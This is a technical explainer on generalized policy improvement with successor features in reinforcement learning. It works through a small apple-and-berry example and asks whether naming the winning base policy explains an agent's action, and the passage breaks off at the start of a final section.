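# Explaining an agent's actions by the base policy that wins generalized policy improvement

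## How the agent chooses an action from its base policies

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a method for reusing old behaviour on a new task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. The agent keeps several policies (rules for acting) that it learned earlier. On the new task, it predicts how much reward each available action would lead to if it followed each policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced GPI in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They paired it with successor features, a way of storing what a policy does that lets the agent make these predictions with little computation.

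An obvious way to explain such an agent's action is to name the stored policy that had the highest prediction. For example, an engineer could report that the robot turned right because its apple-collecting policy had the highest predicted total from there. Whether this explanation is any good depends on details of the computation that are easy to get wrong.

### States, policies and returns

The agent's situation at a given moment is its state, $s$, and each thing it can do there is an action, $a$. After an action the environment moves to a next state $s'$, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The usual score for a policy is its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

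$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. Problems that always end after a few steps don't need a discount, so $\gamma$ can be set to 1 for them.

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The action $a$ need not be the one $\pi$ would pick in $s$, so an agent can use these values to look for a better policy. Under Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem from the 1950s, an agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$ value follows a policy at least as good as $\pi$. GPI extends this method from one policy to a set of them.

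The agent has many tasks in a single environment. The layout of the environment and the effects of actions stay fixed, and each task is a reward function, which specifies how much different things are worth. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values water and food differently as it becomes thirsty or hungry. A base task is one the agent has already trained on, and a base policy is a policy it learned earlier and kept, usually the solution to one base task.

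### Successor features

An action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ combines where the policy leads and how much the things along the way are worth into a single number. When the reward function changes, that number is useless, and the agent would have to evaluate each old policy from scratch. Barreto and colleagues point out that the old policies may be mediocre on the new task, and that the same effort could go into training better ones. Successor features address this problem by representing where the policy leads separately from the rewards.

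Let $\phi(s,a,s')$ be a vector of features, numbers that describe what happened in one step, such as one apple and no berries. Let the task weights $w$ be a vector that gives the worth of each feature in the task at hand. The reward is then the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add up):

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Writing $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ for the features of successive steps and putting this into the definition of the action value gives

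$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \gamma^2 \phi_3 \cdot w + \dots\right]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots\right] \cdot w \;=\; \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over what happens after action $a$ in state $s$ with $\pi$ in charge from then on. The only move is to take $w$ out of the sum, which is legitimate because $w$ is the same at every step. What remains, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the vector of successor features: the expected discounted total of each feature after taking $a$ and then following $\pi$. It depends on the environment and on the policy but not on the task. So an agent that has stored $\psi^\pi$ can evaluate $\pi$ on any new task with one multiplication.

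*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), an introduction for general readers, illustrates this with a commute. One known route to the office covers a distance of 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. The traveller puts a weight of −1.5 on distance and 1 on coffee. When food does not matter, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, the traveller also puts a weight of 1 on food, and the route's value, calculated from the same three stored numbers, is −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

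Any standard method for learning action values can also learn $\psi$, because successor features obey the same recursion, with features in place of rewards. The successor features of a state and action equal the features of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the successor features of the next state and action. An earlier form of the idea is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which stores the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review its uses in machine learning and neuroscience.

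The assumption that reward is $\phi \cdot w$ always holds for a single task, since the reward itself can be made a feature. It is more restrictive across tasks, because the method needs one fixed list of features for all of them, including the new one. An agent whose features count only apples and berries, for example, has no weight to set for a task about saving time. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to use the weights that best fit the new rewards and accept some error.

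### An example with apples and berries

A small decision problem illustrates this. It has two features, apples and berries, with no discounting and no randomness. The agent goes Left or Right from the start state.

In the left room, the agent chooses once between collecting (1.0, 0) and collecting (0.3, 0.7). The first number is the amount of apples and the second is the amount of berries. The right room has two paths. Path A gives (0.5, 0.6) and then leads to a final choice between (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.25). Path B gives (0.2, 0.9) and ends the episode.

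The agent has two base policies. Policy 1 is optimal for the base task in which only apples count, $w = (1, 0)$, and policy 2 for the base task in which only berries count, $w = (0, 1)$. Their successor features at the start follow from what each would do after each first action:

- After Left, policy 1 takes the apples, for (1.0, 0).
- After Right, policy 1 follows path A and then takes the extra apples, because 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 beats the 0.2 on path B. In total it collects (0.7, 0.6), berries it has no use for included.
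- After Left, policy 2 takes (0.3, 0.7).
- After Right, policy 2 follows path B, where 0.9 of berries narrowly beats the 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 available on path A. It collects (0.2, 0.9).

On its own, policy 1 would go Left from the start (1.0 of apples versus 0.7), and policy 2 would go Right (0.9 of berries versus 0.7).

### The GPI rule

Now comes a new task in which apples and berries count equally, $w = (0.5, 0.5)$. The agent has no policy for it. What it can compute is, for each base policy and each action, a candidate value: the predicted return on the new task of taking that action and then following that base policy, which is $\psi$ multiplied by $w$. GPI is the rule that takes, in each state, the action with the highest candidate value over all the base policies:

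$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

At the start of the example there are four candidate values.

| Base policy | First action | Successor features (apples, berries) | Candidate value at $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Left | (1.0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Policy 1 | Right | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.65 |
| Policy 2 | Left | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | Right | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.55 |

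The highest value is 0.65, so the agent goes Right. Policy 1 is the winning policy because its candidate value is the highest in the current state, although on its own it would have gone Left. According to *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021), a GPI agent may even take an action that none of its base policies would take in that state.

The figure of 0.65 is what the agent would collect if it went Right and then followed policy 1 from there on. It may not keep following policy 1, because it computes new candidate values in the next state, and another policy may win. This happens in the 2020 commute example. With weights of −1.5, 1 and 1 on distance, coffee and food, one known route wins at home and takes the traveller to the first café, where a different known route wins and leads to the second café. The resulting trip is better than any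 route the agent knew. Barreto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Neville Mehta and others, which picked one stored policy at the start for the whole task.

Successor features and GPI are separate ideas. GPI needs an action value for each base policy on the new task, but the agent can obtain these values by any method, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states explicitly. Successor features make it computationally practical to have all these values in every state.

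### Why the composed policy is no worse than its parts

Stitching policies together in this way might seem risky. Each candidate value assumes that the agent will follow one base policy to the end, and the agent then breaks the assumption, perhaps at the very next step. Theorem 1 of the paper, which Barreto and colleagues published at the NIPS conference in 2017, rules out any harm from this. Suppose that the agent's estimates of the base policies' action values on the new task are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, for every policy, state and action. Then the policy $\pi$ that GPI produces from these estimates satisfies

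$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

in every state and for every action. With exact values, $\varepsilon = 0$, the last term vanishes and the composed policy does at least as well as every base policy, wherever it starts.

Suppose the candidate values are exact, and the best one for some first action belongs to policy 1. After that action the agent reaches a new state, where continuing with policy 1 is one of the candidates it compares. The agent either continues with policy 1 or finds another candidate with a value at least as high, so switching to the base policy that wins the new comparison cannot lower the expected return. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so an agent that follows GPI, which repeats the comparison at each step, can keep switching policies without lowering its expected return.

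When its value estimates are inexact, the agent can switch to a plan that looks better but isn't. Each such mistake loses at most a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, but mistakes can recur at every step, and the discounted losses can add up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this factor is 40, so estimates that are off by 0.01 can lead to a loss of 0.4 in the worst case. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) treats unreliable estimates as the main practical threat to the guarantee.

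In the apple and berry problem, the values are exact. Rewards are not discounted, which would make the denominator in the theorem's bound zero, but every episode ends after at most three choices, so the stepwise argument can work backward from the end. On the new task, policy 1 alone earns 0.50 by going Left and taking the apples, and policy 2 alone earns 0.55. The GPI agent goes Right, and by the theorem it earns at least 0.65 from there.

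Barreto and colleagues add that the composed policy is strictly better than all the base policies when no single one wins in every state. In that case, for each base policy there is some state where another policy has a higher candidate value, and the GPI agent does better in that state than the base policy would.

Theorem 1 compares the agent with its own base policies. It does not establish how far any of them are from the best possible behaviour, which depends partly on how much the new task resembles the base tasks. In the commute example, an agent that knows no route between the two cafés will never visit one after the other, however hungry it is. The theorem is sometimes stated with an unnecessary condition. Carvalho and colleagues, for example, state it for new task weights that are a weighted sum of the base tasks' weights. The proof uses only a set of policies and their values on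 the new task, regardless of where the policies came from.

### The four-room agent

The apple and berry problem is small enough to check by hand, but it requires no learning. For a system that learns, the natural example is the problem on which Barreto and colleagues first tested GPI.

The agent moves in a square, continuous space that walls divide into four rooms. Each of its four actions (up, down, left, right) moves it 0.05 of the width of the space, with a little random noise. It starts in one room and has to reach a goal region in the farthest one. On the way it can pick up 12 objects by passing over them. Each object belongs to one of 3 classes, which determines its reward. Reaching the goal is always worth 1 and ends the episode, after which all objects reappear. The discount factor is 0.95.

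A task is defined by the rewards for the three classes, which the experimenters drew at random between −1 and 1. An object can therefore be worth a detour or worth avoiding, depending on its class. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, and the agent went through 250 tasks over 5 million steps. Three features record whether the agent is on an object of each class, and a fourth is for the goal. The task weights are the three class rewards followed by a 1.

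The agent is called SFQL because it learns successor features with a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values. It was compared with plain Q-learning and with probabilistic policy reuse, an existing transfer method that also keeps its old policies. At the start of each episode, probabilistic policy reuse draws one policy at random, favouring those that have earned more on the current task, and mixes its actions with those of the policy in training. SFQL's average return was more than 100% higher than that of probabilistic policy reuse, which improved on plain Q-learning by about 100%. These figures come from 30 runs, with each method in the best setting tried for it. More settings were tried for policy reuse (27) than for SFQL (9).

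SFQL had an advantage over its rivals because the authors gave it features that fit the rewards, or the means to recover them. They doubt that this explains the result, since SFQL's lead only appears in the second task and becomes clear from the third. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment in which they ran SFQL with GPI switched off, so that the agent always used the successor features of the current task. This version started out ahead of probabilistic policy reuse but eventually performed at the same level, while the version with GPI stayed ahead.

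The switch they used for this is one line of the algorithm. In line 10 of the pseudocode the agent computes the best candidate value of each policy in the current state and stores the number of the policy with the highest one:

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_k \max_b \; \psi_k(s,b) \cdot w$$

Three lines later, the agent takes the action with the highest candidate value under policy $c$. Choosing the winning policy and then its best action gives the same result as searching over all policy-action pairs at once. GPI was turned off by replacing $c$ with the number of the current task. This changed how much reward the agent received, so the agent's behavior depends on $c$.

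Shrirao and colleagues' 2026 algorithm still selects a policy $c$ in this way, breaking ties by a fixed rule such as taking the smallest index. They test it on a grid-world version of the four rooms, among other problems. Some of the methods that Di Ventura and colleagues classify instead feed a description of the reward into a network that gives the action values directly, so there is no list of policies to search and no winning policy to record. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that searching a list takes more computation as the number of policies grows. By its last task, the four-room agent compares 250 policies with four actions each, or 1,000 candidate values at every step.

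The index $c$ looks like a convenient way to explain why the agent moved left, because the agent has already computed it and it identifies a single policy. It has three limitations, which look manageable. At each step, SFQL ignores $c$ with probability 0.15 and acts at random to explore. The policies it compares include the unfinished one for the current task, so the winner may not be an older policy. And if $c$ is 137, a person still needs to be told what policy 137 does. It is harder to establish whether $c$ is a good explanation of the action on the steps where the agent does use it.

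## Choosing and describing base policies that can be named in an explanation

An engineer can describe a policy such as number 137 using the task weights it was trained on or its successor features, both of which the agent already stores. These two records sometimes lead to different descriptions. If the agent stores many policies, even a good description may not help, because it may fit several of them equally well.

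### Describing a policy by its weights and its feature totals

A policy's training weights give the shortest description of it. In the apple and berry problem, policy 1 has training weights of (1, 0), so "the apple policy" is a natural name. The four-room agent keeps the training weights of every stored policy. If policy 137 had the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.1, 1), an engineer could describe it as "collect class 1, avoid class 2, reach the goal".

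However, GPI never uses the training weights. It compares policies by what they collect, whatever the agent trained them for. For example, Policy 1's winning value of 0.65 for Right consists of 0.35 from apples and 0.30 from berries. Explaining that the agent went Right "because of the apple policy" leaves out almost half of that value.

A better description states both what the policy was trained to do and what it would collect, as in "policy 1, trained to collect apples only, which after Right would collect 0.7 apples and 0.6 berries". The feature totals depend on the state and the first action, so the engineer has to look them up for each decision. For a general description of the policy, the average totals over the starting states are enough.

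Discounting makes the totals harder to read. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a total of 0.7 could mean one object seven steps away or two objects about twenty steps away, so it helps to run the policy a few times and count the objects as well. The features also need names. Barreto and colleagues tested a version of the four-room agent that learned its own features from the first 20 tasks. It reached good performance faster than the version with hand-made features, but its features were active over most of the space and did not correspond to single object classes. The weights and totals of such an agent can't be put into words directly.

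When the weights and the totals disagree, the explanation should lead with the totals, since they produced the candidate value, but it is still worth finding out why they disagree. The most common reason is probably a weight of zero, which neither rewards nor penalizes a feature. Safa Alver and Doina Precup show this effect in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, where an agent collects two types of item on a grid. Policies with a weight of 1 on one type and 0 on the other also picked up items of the second type. When the second weight was negative, the total for that type fell to almost zero.

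An engineer who wants the name "apples only" to be accurate can therefore retrain the policy with a negative weight on berries. This works only where the agent can collect apples without berries. In the right room every path to apples also yields berries, so a policy trained on (1, −1) would still collect (0.7, 0.6) there.

Another possible reason is that training failed. A policy should be the best one in the store on its own training task, which is easy to check by multiplying every policy's successor features by that task's weights. If policy 12 scores higher than policy 137 on policy 137's training task, the label on policy 137 is wrong. The stored successor features can also be inaccurate, and they can change. The four-room agent keeps updating the successor features of whichever old policy wins, so a description written at task 140 may be out of date by task 200.

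### Why near-duplicates make the winner arbitrary

Suppose the agent in the apple and berry problem stores an extra policy, trained on weights of (0.6, 0.4). On its own, this policy goes Right from the start, whereas policy 1 goes Left. After the first move, they make identical choices. In the left room both take the apples, and in the right room both take path A and then the extra apples. Their successor features at the start are therefore the same, and on the new task both have a candidate value of 0.65 for going Right. A tie-breaking rule then determines whether the explanation names "the apple policy" or "the mixed policy".

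When the agent learns its values, near-duplicate base policies rarely tie exactly, and small errors in those values decide which one wins. The winner's lead over the runner-up policy is close to zero even if the action is a clear choice.

The four-room agent is very prone to this problem. To keep the algorithm simple, Barreto and colleagues set no limit on the number of stored policies, which grows by one per task to 250. Three object classes can be sorted into good and bad in only eight ways, so there are on average about 31 policies for each. Policies that share a sorting can still differ, since an object worth 0.9 may justify a detour that an object worth 0.1 does not. But the class rewards are random points in a cube two units wide, and by a rough calculation, the typical distance from one policy's rewards to its nearest neighbour's is about 0.2. The pseudocode also starts each new policy's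 successor features as a copy of the previous policy's, so at the start of task 138, policies 137 and 138 have equal candidate values for every action.

Alver and Precup call two policies reward equivalent if they earn the same expected total reward on every task. Since reward is features times weights, this means their expected undiscounted feature totals are equal. In their grid, policies trained on (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are reward equivalent because both collect everything. They also adapted DIAYN, a method for discovering diverse policies, to this environment and set it to find three. It found only policies that collected all the items and policies that collected none, even when set to find more.

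Reward equivalence is not quite the right test for explanations, because it would miss the duplicate in the apple and berry problem. From the start, the extra policy collects (0.7, 0.6) and policy 1 collects (1.0, 0), but GPI compares what happens after each possible action, and the two policies are identical after each one. An engineer looking for duplicates should therefore compare successor features action by action, over a sample of states, and report closely matching policies as one group with one description.

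### Storing a policy only when its task is new

It is simpler not to store the duplicates at all. Barreto and colleagues suggest a rule for this but did not use it in their experiments. When a new task arrives, the agent estimates the task's weights and measures their distance from the weights of every stored policy. It creates a new policy only if the smallest distance is above a threshold. Alternatively, the agent can store policies up to a maximum number, then overwrite the one whose weights are nearest to the new task's. The replacement should get a new number, or old explanations will refer to the wrong policy.

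The threshold rule keeps every task the agent has met within a known distance of a stored one, which limits how far GPI can fall short of the best possible behaviour. The limit is loose, however. For features of length at most 1, a threshold of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, it allows a loss of 4, whereas reaching the goal in the four rooms is worth 1.

Distance between weights is also a poor measure of whether two policies behave differently. In the apple and berry problem, the best policies for (0.2, 0.8) and (0.45, 0.55) make the same choice in every state, although the weights are 0.35 apart. The weights (0.66, 0.34) and (0.68, 0.32) are only 0.03 apart, but the best policy for the first goes Right from the start and the best policy for the second goes Left. Mark Nemecek and Ron Parr later avoided this problem with a rule that stores a new policy only if the estimated reward it could add is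 large enough.

### One policy per feature

The approach of Alver and Precup produces the policies that are easiest to name. For each of the $n$ features, the agent trains one policy on a task with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. It stops after $n$ policies, which they call a set of independent policies. Each one collects a single feature and leaves the rest alone, so all but one of its successor features are zero and its candidate value reduces to

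$$\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w = w_i \, \psi_i^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The predicted reward is the worth of one feature times the predicted amount of it. This makes the explanation simple. For example, the agent went left because red items are worth 1 each and it expects to collect the most reward from them.

Alver and Precup prove that GPI over this set earns the maximum total reward on every task that the features can express. The proof applies only to environments without randomness, with features that the agent can collect separately. It also ignores discounting, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will collect the reward quickly. The proof doesn't cover the apple and berry problem, because every route to the berries includes some apples.

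In the item grid, two independent policies did well on all 17 test tasks, while policies trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1) failed on tasks where one type of item was harmful. Adding up to three more policies to the independent pair had no effect. The pair still performed best in versions of the grid where the agent sometimes slipped.

The results were much worse in a version of the four rooms that Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) tested in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*. They attribute this to discounting, which rewards speed. The test tasks may also have contributed, because none had negative weights and so policies that had learned to steer around objects gained nothing by it.

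### Optimistic linear support

Alegre and colleagues look for a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every combination of non-negative weights. Their algorithm extends optimistic linear support, a method from research on problems with several objectives. It works as follows:

1. Train one policy for each feature alone, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others.
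2. Find the corner weights, the weights at which the best stored policy changes from one to another. If the set is still missing something, the largest shortfall is at one of these points.
3. For each corner, calculate an optimistic limit on what any policy could earn there, and train a policy for the corner with the most room for improvement.
4. If the feature totals of this policy are new, add it to the set and find the new corners. Stop when no corners are left to try.

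In the apple and berry problem, step 1 gives policies 1 and 2, which collect (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0.9) when they choose their own first action. If $x$ is the weight on apples and $1 - x$ the weight on berries, the two policies are equally good where $x = 0.2x + 0.9(1-x)$, which gives $x \approx 0.53$, and both earn about 0.53 there. No policy can collect more than 1.0 of apples or 0.9 of berries, so the optimistic limit at this corner is 0.95. That is well above 0.53, so the corner is worth trying.

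| Weights (apples, berries) | Feature totals of the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) | Policy 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.9) | Policy 2 |
| (0.53, 0.47) | (0.5, 0.85) | New policy |
| (0.63, 0.37) | (0.7, 0.6) | New policy |
| (0.14, 0.86), (0.56, 0.44), (0.67, 0.33) | No improvement | Stop |

After seven training runs, the agent has four policies. The weights (0.53, 0.47) come from geometry and make a poor name. The totals are more useful here, and "half the apples and most of the berries" fairly describes the first new policy.

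The algorithm always finishes, and GPI over the finished set is optimal for every combination of non-negative weights. If training only gets policies within some margin of the optimum, GPI over the set is also within that margin. The restriction to non-negative weights excludes tasks like those of the four-room agent, where an object can be worth avoiding, though Alegre and colleagues describe it as harmless because rescaling rewards does not change the best policy. An engineer could include these tasks by adding a negated copy of each feature, which doubles the number of features.

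GPI usually needs only some of the policies in the full coverage set. In the apple and berry problem, policies 1 and 2 are enough for the agent to earn the maximum for any mix of apples and berries. Alegre and colleagues found the same in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. There, GPI over the first three policies recovered every policy in the full coverage set. With a simulated robot arm and four features, their method solved the problem after five iterations, while competing methods had not reached that level after 15. In the four rooms, a method that always trains on the task where performance is worst was ahead for five iterations but then stopped improving, while theirs continued to improve.

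These results help anyone who has to describe the policies, but a set can be too small. In the apple and berry problem, suppose the agent has only policy 1 and the new weights are (0.3, 0.7). It goes Right and takes path B, for a return of 0.69. If the set also includes policy 2, the agent takes path A and then the berries, for a return of 0.745.

The number of base policies also affects the length of an explanation. A complete coverage set contains a policy that the agent could follow for a whole episode at no loss, so the explanation can name just that policy. With a smaller set, the agent relies on switching between policies, so the engineer has fewer policies to describe but more changes of winner to report.

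### The option keyboard

The option keyboard, which Barreto and others introduced in 2019, gets more out of a few base policies by adding a controller above GPI. In each state the controller, a learned function $\omega$, outputs a vector of weights, and GPI uses these in place of the task weights:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s, w)$$

The name comes from an analogy in which the base policies are keys and the weights are a chord. If the controller always outputs the task weights, the result is ordinary GPI. Because the controller can change the weights from state to state, it can also produce behaviour that ordinary GPI cannot.

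Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, build the set of base policies for such an agent one policy at a time. They start with a single policy, for example one for equal weights on all features, and train the controller on a series of tasks chosen at corner weights. Then they look for tasks that the keyboard can't solve optimally. They identify such a task when, even after the controller has finished training, some action would earn more than the one the keyboard selects. They train a new base policy for one of these tasks, remove any redundant policies, and repeat until no such task remains.

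The finished set is never larger than the coverage set, and it makes the keyboard optimal for every combination of non-negative weights. The keyboard can also solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features, such as collecting all items of one type before any of the other. The proof assumes that the controller trains to convergence.

In Minecart, a test problem with three features, the keyboard came close to optimal performance with only two or three base policies. In a robot-arm task, its lead over optimistic linear support grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same total amount of experience, and the keyboard used half of its experience to train the controller. Choosing the base tasks at random in the robot-arm task reduced performance less as features were added. This suggests that with many features an engineer could pick base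 tasks that are easy to name without losing much performance, although the paper does not test this.

This makes the explanation more complicated, because the winning value no longer predicts reward on the task. In the apple and berry problem with its new task of (0.5, 0.5), if the controller outputs (0, 1) at the start, policy 2 wins with a value of 0.90 for Right. That value is only the amount of berries it would collect, and the same plan is worth 0.55 on the actual task. If the controller outputs (0.6, 0.8) instead, policy 1 wins, also with 0.90 for Right. The controller learns only from the reward that follows, so its training doesn't favour either output.

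An explanation must therefore report both the weights the controller chose and the policy that won under them. It should also give the winner's value under the real task weights, so that nobody mistakes 0.90 for a forecast. The winning policy does not show why the controller chose those weights.

The result can still be readable. Alegre and colleagues show one run of a simulated car that has to drive fast and keep to the rightmost lane. For the first 10 steps, while that lane is occupied, the controller's weights hardly change and one base policy wins throughout, although the car's basic actions alternate between steering, accelerating and idling. At step 10 the car turns right and a policy for driving in the rightmost lane takes over. The earlier policy returns at step 20 and the car speeds up. The run can therefore be explained as three stretches of driving, which is much easier than explaining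 every action.

### Universal successor features approximators

So far, the winning policy has always come from a fixed list. A universal successor features approximator, introduced by Diana Borsa and colleagues in 2018, is a single neural network that takes a policy vector as an extra input and outputs that policy's successor features. The vector is usually a set of task weights, and it represents the best policy for that task. To choose an action, the agent samples vectors and applies GPI to the policies they represent. The winning policy corresponds to a point in a continuous space, and the agent may never sample that point again.

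When the winner comes from a sampled task vector, the vector supplies part of its description by identifying the task the policy is for. But the network may never have trained on that exact vector, so the feature totals matter more than usual. Near-duplicates are also unavoidable. In the apple and berry problem with exact values, every vector with an apple weight between about 0.14 and 0.56 represents a policy that collects (0.5, 0.85) after Right. On the new task, all of them have the same candidate value, 0.675. One run might report (0.2, 0.8) as the winner and the next (0.45, 0.55), even though the behaviour is the same. It makes more sense to group the sampled vectors by their feature totals and name the group.

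The alternative is to keep the network but fix the list of vectors. Alegre and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments, using one network for all the base policies and storing one vector of task weights for each. The winner is then again a policy that an engineer can describe in advance.

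## Stating what the winning policy explains

An engineer who has good descriptions of the base policies can write "the agent went Right because policy 1 won". A reader could take this sentence to make any of three claims:

- Selection: going Right and then following policy 1 had the highest predicted return of all the plans the agent compared.
- Imitation: the agent went Right because that is what policy 1 does in this state.
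- Forecast: the agent will go on following policy 1.

Only the selection claim holds by construction. GPI searches all pairs of a first action and a base policy, and the winner is the policy in the pair with the highest predicted return, so the claim restates what the agent computed. It fails on steps where the agent explores at random, and the choice of winner is arbitrary when two policies tie. The claim is also about predicted returns, which can be wrong if the agent learned them badly.

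The selection claim is conditional. In their 2020 article, Barreto and colleagues phrase it as a question about what would happen if the agent made a certain decision and followed the best known policy from then on. Shortening this to "policy 1 won" drops the "if", and the claim then sounds as if the agent is imitating policy 1 or will go on to follow it.

### Why the agent may not do what the winner would do

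At the start of the apple and berry problem, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), policy 1 wins with a candidate value of 0.65 for Right. But policy 1 on its own would go Left. Policy 2 would go Right, but its best candidate value is 0.55. So the imitation claim is false here, and someone who watched the agent and guessed which policy it was copying would wrongly name policy 2 as the winner.

The mismatch arises because a policy and GPI rank the same actions with different weights. If policy $i$ is optimal for its base task, with weights $w_i$, then

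$$\text{policy } i\text{'s own action} \in \arg\max_a \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w_i$$

$$\text{the action it wins with} \in \arg\max_a \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

For policy 1, Left leads to (1.0, 0) and Right to (0.7, 0.6). Left is better by 0.3 if only apples count, but Right is better by 0.15 if apples and berries have equal weights. The two actions tie when apples are worth twice as much as berries. When apples are worth less than that, policy 1 can only win with Right, an action it would not take itself.

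This can happen even when the agent has a single base policy. Suppose it has only policy 1, which wins every comparison. GPI becomes ordinary policy improvement, as Barreto and colleagues note for any set in which one policy dominates the others. The agent still goes Right and takes path A. At the end it takes the berries, because 0.25 of berries is worth 0.125 and 0.2 of apples is worth only 0.1. Policy 1 would have gone Left at the start and taken the apples at the end.

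*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* notes that a GPI action may not match any base policy, as these two steps illustrate. Alver and Precup add that GPI can in principle produce many more policies than calling the base policies one after another. Here, calling policy 1 repeatedly would never take the agent into the right room.

An agent with only one base policy must depart from it in some state unless that policy is already optimal for the new task. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) states the standard result that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under a policy does at least as well as that policy, and exactly as well only if the policy was already optimal. An agent that copied its base policy in every state would do exactly as well as that policy, so it can do this only if the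 policy is optimal.

Experiments with learned policies also support this, though less directly. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to pick up televisions, balls, hats and balloons in a three-dimensional room that it saw only through images. The agent met only positive rewards while training on the base tasks, but with GPI it did well on new tasks in which some objects carried negative rewards. In some cases it did considerably better than agents that learned those tasks in the usual way. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that GPI combines the base policies "in a non-trivial way".

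The 2020 article has a simpler case, a grid with coffee and food. The agent has one policy that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. On a task where food is harmful, the agent avoids food, although neither policy learned to avoid anything. Suppose the coffee policy wins while a piece of food lies in its path. Under the imitation claim, the agent will walk over the food, but GPI can choose a first step around it.

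Both experiments measured rewards, and neither compared the agent's actions with the winner's. The avoidance is also limited because GPI only evaluates plans that depart from a base policy at the first action. The agent can step around food in the next cell, but it doesn't plan a detour several steps long. This may be why a similar pair of policies did badly in Alver and Precup's tests on tasks with one harmful type of item.

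### Continuing the episode

In the right room, the agent computes new candidate values. Taking path A and then following policy 1 would collect (0.7, 0.6), worth 0.65. Taking path A and then following policy 2 would collect (0.5, 0.85), worth 0.675, because policy 2 would take the berries at the end. Path B is worth 0.55 under either policy. So policy 2 now wins with path A, even though policy 2 on its own would take path B because it yields slightly more berries.

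After path A, the agent takes the berries. The two policies tie at this step because the episode ends with this choice, leaving no later actions on which they could differ. A program that breaks ties by smallest index would report policy 1 as the winner, although policy 1 would have taken the apples.

| State | Winner | Agent's action | Policy 1's own action | Policy 2's own action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
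| Start | Policy 1 (0.65) | Right | Left | Right |
| Right room | Policy 2 (0.675) | Path A | Path A | Path B |
| After path A | Tie (0.125) | Berries | Apples | Berries |

The agent earns 0.675 in total. If it had followed policy 1 after going Right, it would have taken the apples at the end and earned 0.65, so reading the first result as a forecast would have given the wrong last action and the wrong return. A forecast of at least 0.65 would have been correct, because a GPI agent with exact candidate values never earns less on average than the winning value.

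The forecast fails because the agent doesn't store its plan. The pseudocode for the four-room agent finds the winner again at every step, without using the previous winner. Barreto and colleagues compare this to planning with options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. Each set of successor features acts like an option that stops after one step. The researchers also point out that the highest candidate values across states are generally not the values of any particular policy. The 0.65 at the start and the 0.675 in the right room belong to two different plans.

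It is possible to calculate how much the agent gains by changing its plan. Let $V_t$ be the winning value at step $t$, and let $U_t$ be what the agent would earn from that state by continuing with the winner from the step before. With exact values, the expected return after the first action is

$$V_0 + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma (V_1 - U_1) + \gamma^2 (V_2 - U_2) + \dots\right]$$

None of the differences can be negative, because continuing with the previous winner is always one of the candidates. In the example, $V_1 - U_1 = 0.675 - 0.65 = 0.025$ in the right room, and the difference at the last step is zero. If the agent has only policy 1, the gain of 0.025 comes at the last step instead, where the agent abandons its predicted plan by taking the berries, even though the winner never changes.

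### When imitation and forecast hold

The imitation and forecast claims are independent of each other, as other task weights show. In the table below, the weights on apples and berries add up to 1.

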